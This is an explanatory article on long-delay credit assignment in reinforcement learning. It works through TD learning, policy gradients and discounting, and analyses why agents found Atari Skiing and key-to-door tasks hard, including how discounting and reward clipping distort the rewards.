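# Benchmark Tasks for Long-Delay Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning

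## What is long-delay credit assignment?

Long-delay credit assignment is the problem of working out which past actions caused a reward or penalty that arrives much later. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A chess program that loses on move 60 may have lost because of move 12, but the final result alone doesn't identify that move. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the question to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Sutton's doctoral dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), studied the form of the problem that unfolds over time.

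Standard methods handle short gaps between action and reward well but often fail when the gap is hundreds of steps long. Researchers study this failure with a small set of benchmark tasks: the Atari game Skiing, key-to-door tasks, T-mazes and other memory tests, and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, though its inclusion is disputed.

### The basic terms

Pignatelli and colleagues explain credit with a small diagram in which only the first action affects the outcome. A longer version of that diagram makes a useful running example. An agent starts at a fork and goes up or down into one of two corridors. At every later step it again chooses between two actions, but both move it one place forward. The upper corridor ends in a reward of 1, and the lower one ends in no reward. If a walk takes ten decisions, only the first affects the reward.

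The program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. The *state* is the full situation at a given step (here, which corridor the agent is in and how far along it is), and an *observation* is the part of the state that the agent receives. An *action* is one decision. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities over them, and an *episode* is one complete run from the fork to the end of a corridor. A *reward* is the number the environment sends back after an action, and most rewards here are zero. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so it equals 1 for the upper corridor and 0 for the lower one. This return is undiscounted, so late rewards count as much as early ones.

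A *value function* gives the return an agent can expect from a state if it keeps following its current policy. For an agent that picks at random, the fork has a value of 0.5, every place in the upper corridor a value of 1, and every place in the lower corridor a value of 0. Because the value changes only at the fork, an agent with accurate values could immediately tell which decision mattered. But it starts without them and must estimate them from experience.

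Any policy that goes up at the fork is optimal here, whichever foot it steps with afterwards. An action can therefore be optimal without deserving credit. The later steps of a successful walk are all optimal, but none of them contributed to its success.

### Passing credit back one step at a time

Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates a value estimate from the next reward and the next state's estimate, without waiting for the end of the episode. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, illustrates the idea with a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If Monday's forecast is a 50% chance and Tuesday's is 75%, a TD method raises its forecast for days like Monday straight away. A conventional method waits for Saturday. As an update rule for the value V of a state s, with r the reward received and s′ the state that follows,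 the simplest version reads

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

where α is the step size, a fraction that sets how far each update moves the estimate, and γ is the discount factor, which can stay at 1 for the moment.

In the upper corridor, with a step size of α = 0.5 and every estimate starting at zero, the first walk that reaches the reward changes only the estimate for the last place, from 0 to 0.5. On the second, the last place rises to 0.75 and the place before it rises to 0.25. Each successful walk moves credit back one more place, and each newly reached place gets half as much as the previous one did when it was first reached. Credit reaches the choice at the fork on the tenth success, when the estimate for going up becomes 1/1024, against a true value of 1. That estimate reaches one half after nineteen successes. With a step size of 0.1, reaching one half takes nearly a hundred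 successes, and about five thousand in a corridor of 500 decisions.

Until the credit arrives, the estimates are systematically too low, and this error is the *bias* of TD learning. With so little noise in the corridor, even an estimate of 1/1024 would lead to the right choice, since the alternative's estimate is zero, but slightly more noise would hide the difference. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) shows that for delayed rewards, the number of updates TD needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay. In the corridor, with a fixed step size and no branching after the fork, the number grows only in proportion to the corridor's length, so exponential growth should be read as a possibility rather than a rule for every task. Some versions of TD add up several real rewards before using an estimate, which carries credit back several steps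 at a time but adds noise.

Despite its drawbacks, TD learning is useful because it makes good use of scarce experience. Sutton gives the example of a game position known from long practice to lose 90% of the time. Suppose a player reaches that position from a new one and happens to win. Learning from the final outcome alone would rate the new position as good, whereas TD learning rates it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses. The lucky win has little effect on that rating.

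### Crediting everything with what followed

A policy gradient method works on the policy directly and makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, write the update from a single episode as

Δθ = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ; θ) · Rₜ

Here θ is the agent's adjustable numbers, π(aₜ | hₜ; θ) is the probability the agent gave to the action it took at step t given what it had observed so far, and Rₜ is the sum of all rewards from step t to the end. The gradient term is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more probable, and multiplying by Rₜ scales the change.

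The first walk through the upper corridor reinforces the choice at the fork at full strength, so delay alone does not slow this method down. The walk also reinforces the choice of left or right foot at each of the nine idle steps just as strongly, although that choice does not affect the reward. Over many episodes the updates for the idle steps cancel, because reward follows either foot equally often. In any one episode they do not cancel, and the resulting scatter is the method's *variance*.

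Hung and colleagues measure the quality of an update by a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average update divided by the update's variance. Suppose an agent in the corridor chooses between its two options with equal probability at every step and has one adjustable number per step (the log-odds of one option over the other). The ratio for a walk of N decisions is then 1/(2N − 1), which is 1/19 for ten decisions and 1/999 for five hundred. Averaging over a batch of independent episodes raises the ratio in proportion to the size of the batch, so the longer corridor needs about fifty times as many episodes to produce an update of the same quality. In a neural network, all the steps share the same weights, so noise from the idle steps also disturbs the choice at the fork, which doesn't happen when each step has its own number.

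The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, a learned prediction of the return, from Rₜ. A perfect baseline would remove the idle noise, because once the agent is in the upper corridor, the prediction and the return are both 1 and their difference is 0. But the agent has to learn the baseline from the same delayed reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that when chance affects what happens along the way, an estimate built on full returns has to average over all the possible futures, which a long delay makes much harder.

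### What discounting does to a late reward

Most practical agents also reduce the variance by giving late rewards less weight. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, so the discounted return from step t is rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one 500 steps away keeps about 0.7%. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is the number of steps after which the weight has fallen to about 37%.

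| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Weight at 10 steps | Weight at 100 steps | Weight at 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 25 steps | 66% | 1.7% | under 0.000001% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.998 | 500 steps | 98% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 99% | 90% | 61% |

Discounting reduces the number of rewards that effectively enter each update, which makes the updates less noisy. Hung and colleagues describe this as trading variance for bias, since the agent no longer learns to maximise the plain sum of rewards. They note that this also limits how far ahead the agent's behaviour can adapt, to roughly a few effective horizons.

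Two things can go wrong beyond that ceiling. Suppose the reward of 1 lies 500 steps past the fork and γ is 0.99. Going up is then worth about 0.0066 and going down is worth 0. Going up still ranks higher, but the gap is so small that ordinary estimation error can hide it. Now suppose the lower corridor gives a reward of 0.01 at its entrance. Going down then has the higher discounted return, so an agent that learned perfectly would choose it and give up a reward a hundred times larger. More training fixes the estimation error but not the changed ranking, because going down is the optimal choice under that discount factor.

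### Four ways to fail

An agent that scores badly on a task with a late reward may have a credit assignment problem, or it may have another problem that produces a similar score.

An agent may fail a long-delay task because it never finds the reward, in which case a better method of credit assignment would not help. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of small diagnostic experiments, including one called "deep sea". The agent starts at the top left of a square grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right each time. Each move to the right carries a tiny penalty, and only an unbroken run of moves to the right earns the reward of 1. On a grid with N rows, random play succeeds with probability 2 to the power −N, which is about one in a million for 20 rows, and the experiment goes up to 50. Of three standard agents, only the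 one designed for systematic *exploration* (trying actions in order to find rewards not yet seen) continued to succeed as the grid grew.

An agent may also fail because it has forgotten what it saw. The same suite has a test in which the first observation shows one of two signals, the signal then disappears, and the agent must choose the matching action at the last step. The reward depends only on that last action and follows it immediately, so linking the action to the reward is trivial. An agent with no memory learned nothing when the test was longer than one step. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary from each step to the next, did well up to 30 steps and guessed beyond that. Osband and colleagues attribute this limit to the agent's training procedure, which passed error signals back through only 30 steps.

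Memory and credit assignment are easy to confuse because both can involve a long gap. Hung and colleagues separate them with two tasks. In Passive Visual Match, a coloured square is in plain view at the start, the agent then spends 30 seconds collecting apples in another room, and at the end it must pick out the same colour from four. Their memory-equipped agent solved this with γ = 0.96, an effective horizon of under two seconds of play. This short horizon was enough because the choice that earns the reward comes just before it. In Active Visual Match, the agent must search for the square. The search needs credit for a reward that arrives more than 30 seconds later, so an agent with a short horizon fails.

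In the long corridor example, the agent's only difficulty is credit assignment. Random play reaches the reward half the time, so exploration is not an obstacle. The agent can see which corridor it is in, so it doesn't need to remember its choice. It still has to connect the choice at the fork to the reward at the far end. TD learning passes value back to the fork too slowly, and discounting may make the reward too small to affect the choice there.

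The last possibility is that the data still contain the link between the choice and its reward, but noise obscures it. If the corridor also gives random rewards, they enter the return used to credit the choice at the fork. Key-to-door tasks place such distractor rewards between the choice and its outcome. If larger batches help, that is a sign of noise, because averaging can't restore a reward that the discount factor has almost removed.

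The causes also combine, and a lack of memory can make credit assignment fail. If the two corridors look identical and the agent has no memory, TD learning gives places in both the same intermediate value, so going up at the fork gets no credit, however long training lasts.

### Delayed reward and sparse reward

Delayed and sparse rewards tend to occur together, but they are separate properties. Arjona-Medina and colleagues write that delayed rewards are "often episodic or sparse", where episodic means that the reward comes only at the end. Rewards are *sparse* if most steps give none. A reward is *delayed* if many decisions separate it from the action that led to it. The corridor's reward is both. The vanishing-signal test has a sparse reward, given once per episode, but it is not delayed because the deciding action comes immediately before it. A task can also give rewards at nearly every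 step and still have a badly delayed one, if an early choice changes only what happens at the end, so that almost all the feedback is unrelated to that choice.

When rewards are sparse, the main difficulty is finding them, whereas a delay makes it hard to tell which earlier actions led to a reward. A method that rewards an agent for visiting unfamiliar places may therefore greatly improve its score on a sparse task without improving its credit assignment.

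A diagnostic benchmark tries to vary one difficulty and hold the others constant. Large video games require many abilities at once, so a low score has many possible explanations. Osband and colleagues ask that an experiment target a single issue, remove confounding factors, and come in a range of sizes, so that researchers can see how performance changes with difficulty. The sharp drop at 30 steps in their memory test was informative because nothing else in the task had changed. A comparable test of credit assignment would lengthen the delay while keeping the reward where random play often finds it, all relevant information visible to the agent, and unrelated rewards constant.

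## Why is Atari Skiing hard to learn?

Activision released Atari Skiing in 1980 as a game for the Atari 2600 console, not as a test of long-delay credit assignment. It entered reinforcement learning as one of 57 Atari games on which researchers compare agents. The length of its delay depends on how fast the player skis, so an experimenter can't vary the delay alone. The rules are simple, though, and we can work out with a little arithmetic how each possible cause of failure would affect the score.

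### The course and the score

The player steers a skier down a slope, through gates (pairs of flags) and around trees, and tries to reach the bottom as fast as possible. Farama's documentation for *Skiing* lists three actions: left, right and no action. The skier moves fastest with the skis pointing straight down and slows as the skis turn across the slope, almost stopping once they are horizontal. Each missed gate adds five seconds to the player's time.

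The agent's score is this time in hundredths of a second, with a minus sign. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives −3,272 as the best possible score. In a high-score contest thread that Ze_ro (2009) started, one player lists 32.72 seconds as the fastest recorded human time for Game 1, the first of the cartridge's ten runs. The match suggests that the "best possible" score is a human record, not a proven limit. It also identifies the emulator's only game mode, which Farama doesn't describe further, as Game 1. Arcade History's *Skiing [Model AG-005]* lists Game 1 as a novice run with 20 gates, so missing all of them costs 100 seconds, or 10,000 points.

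Published descriptions disagree about when the agent receives its reward. Badia and colleagues write that it comes only at the end. Wang and Ueda (2021), in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, describe a small negative reward at every step for elapsed time, with the gate penalties added at the finish. The emulator's documentation counts seconds as negative reward but doesn't specify when the agent receives it. The scores of trained agents favour Wang and Ueda's version, as explained below under reward clipping. In both versions, the agent receives the penalty for a missed gate only at the finish, and this long delay made Skiing a standard example of the credit assignment problem.

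The game runs at 60 frames per second, and in the usual setup each action lasts four frames. Each decision therefore lowers the score by 100 × 4/60, or about 6.7 points, while a missed gate lowers it by 500, as much as 75 decisions. Wang and Ueda report that a run takes about 500 decisions under a nearly optimal policy, about 1,300 under random play, and about 4,500 when the player slows down a lot.

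These numbers are consistent. A run of 32.72 seconds is 491 decisions long. Random play scores −17,098 on average, and 1,300 decisions account for about 8,700 of those points. The remaining 8,400 correspond to about 17 missed gates.

Random play gets through about three gates per run, so the agent's data contain both passed and missed gates from the start, and exploration is not the main obstacle. The game also requires little memory, because the top of the screen shows how many gates the skier has not yet passed. At the finish, that number is the number of gates missed.

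### How little an early gate weighs

A gate near the top of the slope comes 400 or more decisions before the finish. With γ = 0.99, a common choice for Atari agents, a 500-point penalty at that distance is discounted to 500 × 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 9 points, which is little more than the time penalty for a single decision. The penalty for a gate 50 decisions from the finish is discounted only to about 300 points, so the agent gets a usable signal about the last few gates and almost none about the first. Raising γ to 0.998 (an effective horizon of 500 decisions) increases the early gate's discounted penalty to about 224 points, and raising it to 0.9998 (a horizon of 5,000) increases it to about 462.

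The game also combines the penalties into one sum, so a skier who misses 17 gates receives a single penalty of 8,500 points that does not show which gates were missed. The agent has to work this out by comparing many runs. Suppose that random play passes each gate about 16% of the time, independently of the others. For any one gate, the total penalty from the other 19 then varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 790 points, which is more than the 500-point penalty for missing that gate. A longer horizon restores the weight of the early gates but does not reduce this noise.

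### Why waiting can beat finishing

Discounting also gives the agent an incentive to delay finishing, as Wang and Ueda point out, because the penalty comes at the finish and counts for less the later it arrives. The rules of the game are enough to calculate how strong this incentive is.

Suppose the skier has missed n gates and is about to cross the line. Crossing now costs 500n points. Waiting for one more decision costs 6.7 points now and 500n points one step later, for a discounted total of 6.7 + γ · 500n. Waiting is the cheaper option whenever

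500n · (1 − γ) > 6.7

If one pause is worthwhile, so is the next, because the skier faces the same trade-off after each pause. Whether pausing is worthwhile doesn't depend on where the skier is on the slope, as long as the number of gates missed by the end stays the same, although the gain from pausing shrinks with distance from the finish. An agent that waits forever incurs a total discounted penalty of only 6.7/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that is 667 points, less than the 1,000-point penalty for missing two gates.

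At γ = 0.99, stopping on the slope gives a higher discounted return than finishing for any skier who misses two or more gates. At γ = 0.998, the threshold is seven missed gates. At γ = 0.9998, it would be 67, but the course has only 20 gates. A beginner misses about 17, so at either of the lower discount factors it can raise its discounted return by not finishing.

Stalling then makes the original problem worse. Wang and Ueda observe that an agent whose discount factor is too low learns to take longer runs, and longer runs need a higher discount factor. With γ = 0.998, a gate missed 400 decisions before the finish counts for 224 points. If stalling extends the gap to 4,000 decisions, the same gate counts for less than a fifth of a point. They therefore recommend a horizon longer than the 500 decisions a good run seems to require. Their choice of about 5,000 also covers the longest stalled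 runs.

The next table compares a clean run at record pace, a fast run that misses all 20 gates, and five minutes of stalling without finishing. The figures are calculations from the rules above, not experimental results.

| Way of playing | No discounting | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.998 | γ = 0.9998 | γ = 0.99, clipped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run (491 decisions) | −3,272 | −662 | −2,086 | −3,118 | −99.3 |
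| Race past every gate (444 decisions) | −12,960 | −774 | −6,074 | −11,983 | −98.8 |
| Stall for five minutes (4,500 decisions) | −30,000 | −667 | −3,333 | −19,782 | −100.0 |

Leaving aside the last column, the clean run always has the highest return, so discounting alone never makes it optimal to miss gates. But at γ = 0.99 the clean run beats stalling by only 5 points out of more than 660, a margin that ordinary estimation error would easily hide. Stalling also beats racing at 0.99 and 0.998, although stalling scores far lower in the game itself. An agent that starts out missing most of the gates can raise its discounted return by slowing down long before it can ski cleanly. Once it stops, it no longer reaches the finish, where it could learn about the gates from the penalty. At γ = 0.9998 the three strategies rank in the same order as they do without discounting.

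### Reward clipping

Many Atari agents never receive the full gate penalty. Scores differ enormously between games, so the conventional setup clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1 before the agent learns from it. This allows the same training parameters to be used for every game.

In Skiing, clipping reduces both the 6.7-point penalty for each decision and the penalty at the finish, which can reach 10,000 points, to 1 point each. Missing every gate is then penalized no more than taking one extra decision, so the best policy is to reach the bottom in as few decisions as possible. In the last column of the table, the run that misses every gate has the best score.

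Clipped rewards no longer contain the information about the gates, so no method of credit assignment can recover it. Even a method that handled long delays perfectly would only learn to race slightly faster. Wang and Ueda say that Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to deep Q-learning, cannot learn Skiing from its clipped rewards, so its score on this game is not a fair comparison with theirs.

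Rainbow's score of −12,958 suggests that the reward arrives throughout a run, not all at the end. Whatever mix of time and penalties produced that score, an average run can't have lasted more than 130 seconds. If all the reward came at the end, clipping would have made every run worth exactly −1. With discounting, the best policy would then have been to delay the end as long as possible, and Rainbow should have scored worse than random play. It scored better, as one would expect if each decision brought its own negative reward for the time it took.

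### What the scores suggest about behaviour

A final score combines time and penalties, so it can be evidence of how an agent skied but not proof.

| Player | Score | A behaviour that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest recorded human time | −3,272 | 33 seconds, no gates missed |
| Human baseline | −4,337 | 43 seconds with no gates missed, or 38 seconds with one |
| Rainbow | −12,958 | 30 seconds, all 20 gates missed |
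| Random play | −17,098 | 87 seconds, 17 gates missed |
| DQN, as run by Wang and Ueda | −29,751 | Nearly five minutes without finishing |

Rainbow's score is close to what would be expected if the clipping argument is correct. If the agent missed 20 gates, 10,000 points of the score are penalties and the rest corresponds to a run of 29.6 seconds. That is three seconds faster than the record for a run through the gates, and a skier who ignored the gates could plausibly save about that much. The score would also fit 15 missed gates and a run of 55 seconds, so a recording of the agent's play would be better evidence than the score.

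DQN (the deep Q-network, an early, widely copied Atari agent) seems at first to stall clearly because of discounting. Its score of −29,751 points is equivalent to 4,463 decisions if it reflects only elapsed time. Wang and Ueda report 4,500 decisions for very slow runs. That is 18,000 frames, or exactly five minutes, which suggests that a time limit ended those runs before the skier reached the bottom. Such limits vary between experiments. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) allows 30 minutes, enough for a stalled skier to lose 180,000 points.

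If this DQN agent stalls, the cause is more likely to be wrong value estimates than the discount factor. Wang and Ueda trained it with the same settings as their own successful agent, including full-size rewards and a discount factor of about 0.9998, and accurate value estimates would not favor stalling under those settings. The two agents differed only in the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and DQN's loss was unstable or diverged on all the difficult games in that experiment. The high discount factor may have contributed by making training less stable, an effect that Wang and Ueda describe for DQN in general. The remedy for diverging estimates is a more stable way of learning, rather than the higher discount factor needed by an agent that waits because its discount factor is too low.

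Skiing probably held out for so long partly because its human baseline is unusually strong. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) argues that the commonly used human scores are those of beginners. On a scale where random play is 0% and the baseline player is 100%, the median world record across the Atari games is about 4,400%. On Skiing, however, the record is only 108%, so the baseline player had already covered 92% of the distance from random play to the record. Even at record pace, a skier can miss only two gates and still beat that player. An agent that passes the human score on many other Atari games may still play them far from perfectly, but to pass it on Skiing, the agent must learn almost the whole task.

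### How agents learned to pass the gates

The agents R2D2, Agent57, C-DQN and MEME all learned Skiing using versions of TD learning with discount factors very close to 1. None had a special mechanism for tracing the final penalty back to particular gates.

The simplest demonstration used the existing agent R2D2, a descendant of DQN that has a recurrent network and learns from many copies of the game running in parallel. Badia and colleagues ran it with γ = 0.9999, an effective horizon of 10,000 decisions, and it passed the human score on Skiing. However, the same setting made the agent very unstable across the full set of games and lowered its scores. Wang and Ueda also found that a high discount factor did not always help. It forces the agent to predict rewards far in the future, which in many games have little to do with the current decision.

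Agent57 (Badia et al.) trains 32 policies instead of relying on one discount factor for every game. Each policy has its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999, and differs in how strongly it is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. Before each run, a controller picks a policy by treating the choice as a *bandit* problem, a repeated choice among options whose rewards are unknown. It favours policies that have scored well in recent runs but still tries the others occasionally.

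The controller ranks policies by their undiscounted return. This matters in Skiing because a policy that stalls may do well on the discounted return it was trained on but lose tens of thousands of points when the return is undiscounted. On Skiing, the controller switched to a high discount factor soon after the agent began to learn.

Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games, and Skiing was the last game on which it did so. It passed the baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing, about 41 years of continuous play. Badia and colleagues attribute this to the high discount factor, which makes returns vary more and so requires more data. The agent also trained on sequences of 160 decisions, less than a third of a good run. No sequence included both an early gate and the finish, so information about the penalty had to pass from later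 sequences to earlier ones through the value estimates, as in the corridor example. Agent57's final score on Skiing was −4,203, only 134 points better than the human baseline.

C-DQN, the agent that Wang and Ueda introduced, reached −3,697 with less than 0.1% of Agent57's computation. It addresses the instability directly. DQN applies TD learning to Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. To keep the target of each update steady, it takes the next state's estimate from a frozen copy of the network, Q̃, and refreshes the copy every few thousand updates. But each refresh moves the target, and nothing prevents the error from growing at every refresh until the estimates diverge. For each recorded step, C-DQN calculates two squared errors and reduces whichever is larger:

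max { [r + γ max Q̃(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² , [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² }

Each inner max runs over the next actions a′. The first error uses the frozen copy, the second uses the current network on both sides, and the loss is the larger of the two. A refresh makes the copy identical to the current network, so the first error becomes equal to the second, which the refresh leaves unchanged. The loss before the refresh was at least as large as the second error, so a refresh can't increase it. This guarantee applies to the loss on a fixed set of recorded experience and doesn't cover the quality of the policy.

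Reducing only the second error would also prevent divergence, but credit would move much more slowly over long distances. Wang and Ueda show that in a simple chain of states, learning time with this method grows with the square of the chain's length, whereas with ordinary Q-learning it grows in proportion to the length. An agent trained on the second error alone had a very small loss but hardly learned to play Pong. Using the larger of the two errors keeps most of DQN's speed because, in practice, the error against the frozen copy is usually larger.

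For Skiing, Wang and Ueda left the rewards unclipped and rescaled the value estimates instead, so the penalty for missed gates kept its size relative to the time penalty. They set the discount factor with a rule based on how often rewards arrive during early random play, which they tuned to give about 0.9998 for this game. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison with Agent57 unfair, since Agent57 had to find its own discount factor. Their test score also comes from the best checkpoints of training runs that fluctuated widely. A lower learning rate made the runs smoother, but the agent then tended to get stuck in mediocre policies. The fair comparison is with the DQN agent, which had the same settings and scored 26,000 points less.

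MEME, Kapturowski and colleagues' successor to Agent57, passed the human score on Skiing with 721 times fewer frames than Agent57, the largest improvement on any of the 57 games. It needed about 108 million frames, or three weeks of continuous play. MEME's highest discount factor is 0.9997, a horizon of about 3,300 decisions, at which stalling would become attractive only after 45 missed gates. The extra speed came from other changes. MEME computes its targets with the current network instead of a periodically refreshed frozen copy, so new information spreads sooner. To keep training stable, it discards updates that would push an estimate further from the frozen copy's estimate when the two are already far apart. It also trains all of its policies on every run, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had played the run.

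When Kapturowski and colleagues removed these parts one at a time on eight games, performance fell most when they returned to frozen targets without the limit on updates. They also used these games, which included Skiing, to tune the agent's settings, so the improvement on Skiing may be somewhat larger than it would be on a game not used for tuning. MEME still passed the human baseline on all 57 games when the emulator randomly repeated some of the agent's previous actions, which rules out that it had merely memorised a sequence of moves.

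Wang and Ueda described C-DQN's −3,697 as the best result then known. The community leaderboard *Atari Games on Atari 2600 Skiing*, on Papers With Code 2, lists a slightly better −3,660 from 2020 for Go-Explore, an agent built mainly for exploration. It also lists two scores of 0, which are impossible for a completed run because the clock is always running. All of these agents date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores reflect how the game was first learned and may not match the best current performance.

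Go-Explore and C-DQN differ by about a third of a second, well within the uncertainty of C-DQN's average. Even a run at record pace would score −3,772 with one missed gate, so both agents must have missed fewer than one gate per run on average. Agents that miss so few gates improve their scores by steering more tightly between the flags, which saves time but has little to do with the delayed penalty.

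## What do key-to-door tasks add to a plain delay?

Key-to-door tasks fill the delay with rewards that have nothing to do with the action the agent needs to learn. Early in each episode, the agent can pick up a key. It then spends a long time collecting unrelated rewards before reaching a door, where it gets a reward only if it took the key. Hung and colleagues designed the task and described it in a 2018 preprint, published in 2019. Unlike in Skiing, the experimenter sets both the length of the delay and the amount of noise in it.

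### The three phases

The original version is a first-person 3D maze in which the agent makes 15 decisions per second. The agent spends the first five seconds (75 decisions) in two small connected rooms with a key at a random spot. If the agent touches the key, it gets no reward, but the key disappears and a black rectangle covers much of the view for a second.

The environment then moves the agent to a square room for 30 seconds, or 450 decisions. The room has 120 free places, and each holds an apple with probability 0.3, so there are 36 apples on average. The agent gets 5 points for each apple it touches, and apples don't grow back. In the last phase the agent stands in a short corridor with a locked door. If it took the key, it can walk through the door and collect 10 points, and otherwise it gets nothing.

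An agent that gathers every apple scores about 190 points if it also opens the door and about 180, or 95% as much, if it ignores the key. The total score is therefore a poor measure of credit assignment, and Hung and colleagues mainly report the reward from the last phase. Taking the key does not reduce the number of apples the agent can gather, because the first phase lasts five seconds whatever the agent does.

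Exploration and memory problems contribute less to failure. An agent wandering the first rooms sometimes finds the key, so the data contain some successes from the start. The agent also doesn't need memory to act well at the end, because it should walk to the door whether or not it has the key. It does need memory to predict the reward behind the door, which matters for methods that learn value estimates.

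### Separate controls for delay and noise

Nothing the agent does in the first phase changes the apple room, so an experimenter can alter that room without changing the key or the door.

A longer stay in the apple room lengthens the delay but adds no reward once the agent has collected all the apples, because they don't grow back. A very short stay would affect the reward, because the agent would leave apples behind and its total would depend on its speed.

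To change the noise, Hung and colleagues altered the apples in three ways. They made them worthless, which leaves a plain delay. They placed exactly 36 apples in the room, which keeps the usual average of 180 points but makes the total the same in every episode for an agent that gathers them all. They also made each apple worth r points with probability 1/r and nothing otherwise. The average total is then 36 points for every r, while its variance is

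Var(A) = 36 (r − 0.3)

where A is the total apple reward in an episode. Raising r from 1 to 10 increases the variance from about 25 to about 350 without changing the length of the delay or the average reward.

### How apple rewards hide the value of the key

Hung and colleagues derived the effect of this variance on a policy gradient, without discounting (γ = 1). Let D be the reward from the door. A baseline removes the average return, so A and D now stand for the amounts by which each reward differs from its average. Let g be the sum of the gradient terms for the decisions in the first phase:

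g = Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ; θ), summed over the first phase

The agent earns nothing in the first phase, so the same later rewards multiply every decision made there. The update for those decisions is

Δθ = g (A + D) = gA + gD

The number of apples does not depend on whether the agent took the key. A averages zero and is independent of g, so the term gA also averages zero. The average update is therefore E[gD], the same as without apples, and the apples would do no harm if data were unlimited.

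In a single episode, however, gA is rarely zero. Its contribution to the variance of the update is Var(A) multiplied by C, the average squared length of g. The term gD contributes the variance that would exist without apples. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is then

SNR ≈ ‖E[gD]‖² / ( Var(A) · C + Var(gD) )

The result is approximate because the agent's memory of the first phase might slightly affect how it gathers apples, and the derivation ignores this.

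The variance of the apple rewards appears only in the ratio's denominator. When it is large, doubling it halves the ratio. The average apple reward doesn't appear because the baseline removes it, so a guaranteed 180 points would add no noise. The length of the apple phase doesn't appear either. Without discounting, a longer wait in an empty room would not make the updates for the first phase noisier, though in a neural network the decisions made during the wait would still disturb the shared weights.

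A baseline that uses only what the agent has seen so far can't remove this noise, because the number of apples is random and the agent can't see the apple room while it is deciding about the key. Even a perfect prediction made in the first phase leaves the full variance of A. Larger batches help, but Hung and colleagues point out that for any batch size, some level of apple variance cancels the gain.

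TD learning faces a related problem. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) notes that a value function has to predict all later rewards, including unrelated ones, which add noise to its training targets. In the original task, having the key adds 10 points to an unpredictable total of around 180.

### A worked example

If an agent collects every apple, its reward from the standard apple phase has a variance of 5² × 120 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 630. Hung and colleagues give this figure for Active Visual Match, which uses the same apple room. The standard deviation is about 25 points, two and a half times the reward behind the door.

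Suppose we compare the average return of n episodes with the key and n episodes without it, and that the agent always opens the door when it can. The expected difference is 10 points, and its standard error is

√(630/n + 630/n)

With n = 50, this is 5.02. The difference therefore reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for distinguishing an effect from chance, after about 50 episodes with the key and 50 without it.

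The formula for the signal-to-noise ratio gives the same answer. In a simplified version of the task, the whole first phase is one decision to take or leave the key. The agent does each half the time, and its only adjustable number is the log-odds of taking the key. Then g is ½ and D is 5 when it takes the key, and g is −½ and D is −5 when it doesn't. Their product is always 2.5, so the squared average update is 6.25. C is ¼, so the apples contribute a variance of 630/4 = 157.5. The ratio is about 1/25 for one episode and about 4 for a hundred, so with a hundred episodes the average update is about two standard errors from zero.

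Discounting, the usual remedy for variance, makes this worse. Every apple comes before the door, so discounting shrinks the door's reward more than any apple's. If the luck in the apple total is spread evenly over the 450 decisions, using γ = 0.998 reduces the standard deviation of the apple rewards from 25 to 17 points. But it also shrinks the door's reward from 10 points to 4, so the comparison takes about 280 episodes in total instead of 100. With γ = 0.99, the door is worth about a tenth of a point and the comparison takes about 95,000 episodes.

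Raposo and colleagues saw both sides of this trade-off. They also tested a simple ball-catching game in which all rewards come at the end, with nothing unrelated in between. Their standard agent did best in that game with a discount factor close to 1. They write that a high discount factor isn't generally better in key-to-door, because it gives weight to the distractor rewards as well as the door's reward.

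### Why learning takes far more than 100 episodes

The calculation assumes that the agent takes the key in half of its episodes. An untrained agent takes it much less often. The same comparison needs about 530 episodes if the agent takes the key in 5% of them, and about 2,500 if it does so in 1%. Training can also make accidental pickups rarer. In another of Hung and colleagues' three-phase tasks, an agent without a special mechanism for credit assignment developed a habit of walking to the same corner in the first phase.

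The calculation also assumes that having the key always leads to the reward. Early in training, the agent may have the key but not walk through the door. If it walks through only half the time, the average benefit of the key falls to 5 points, and the number of episodes needed roughly quadruples.

We also knew which episodes to compare, but the agent isn't told that the key is what matters. The update credits all 75 turning and walking decisions in the first phase with the same return. Suppose that each decision has its own parameter and that only one decision determines whether the agent gets the key. The signal stays at 6.25, but C is now 75 times as large. The signal-to-noise ratio falls to about 1/2,000, compared with 1/74 for the same 75 decisions without apples. In this simplified model, the apples alone increase the amount of data needed about 27-fold.

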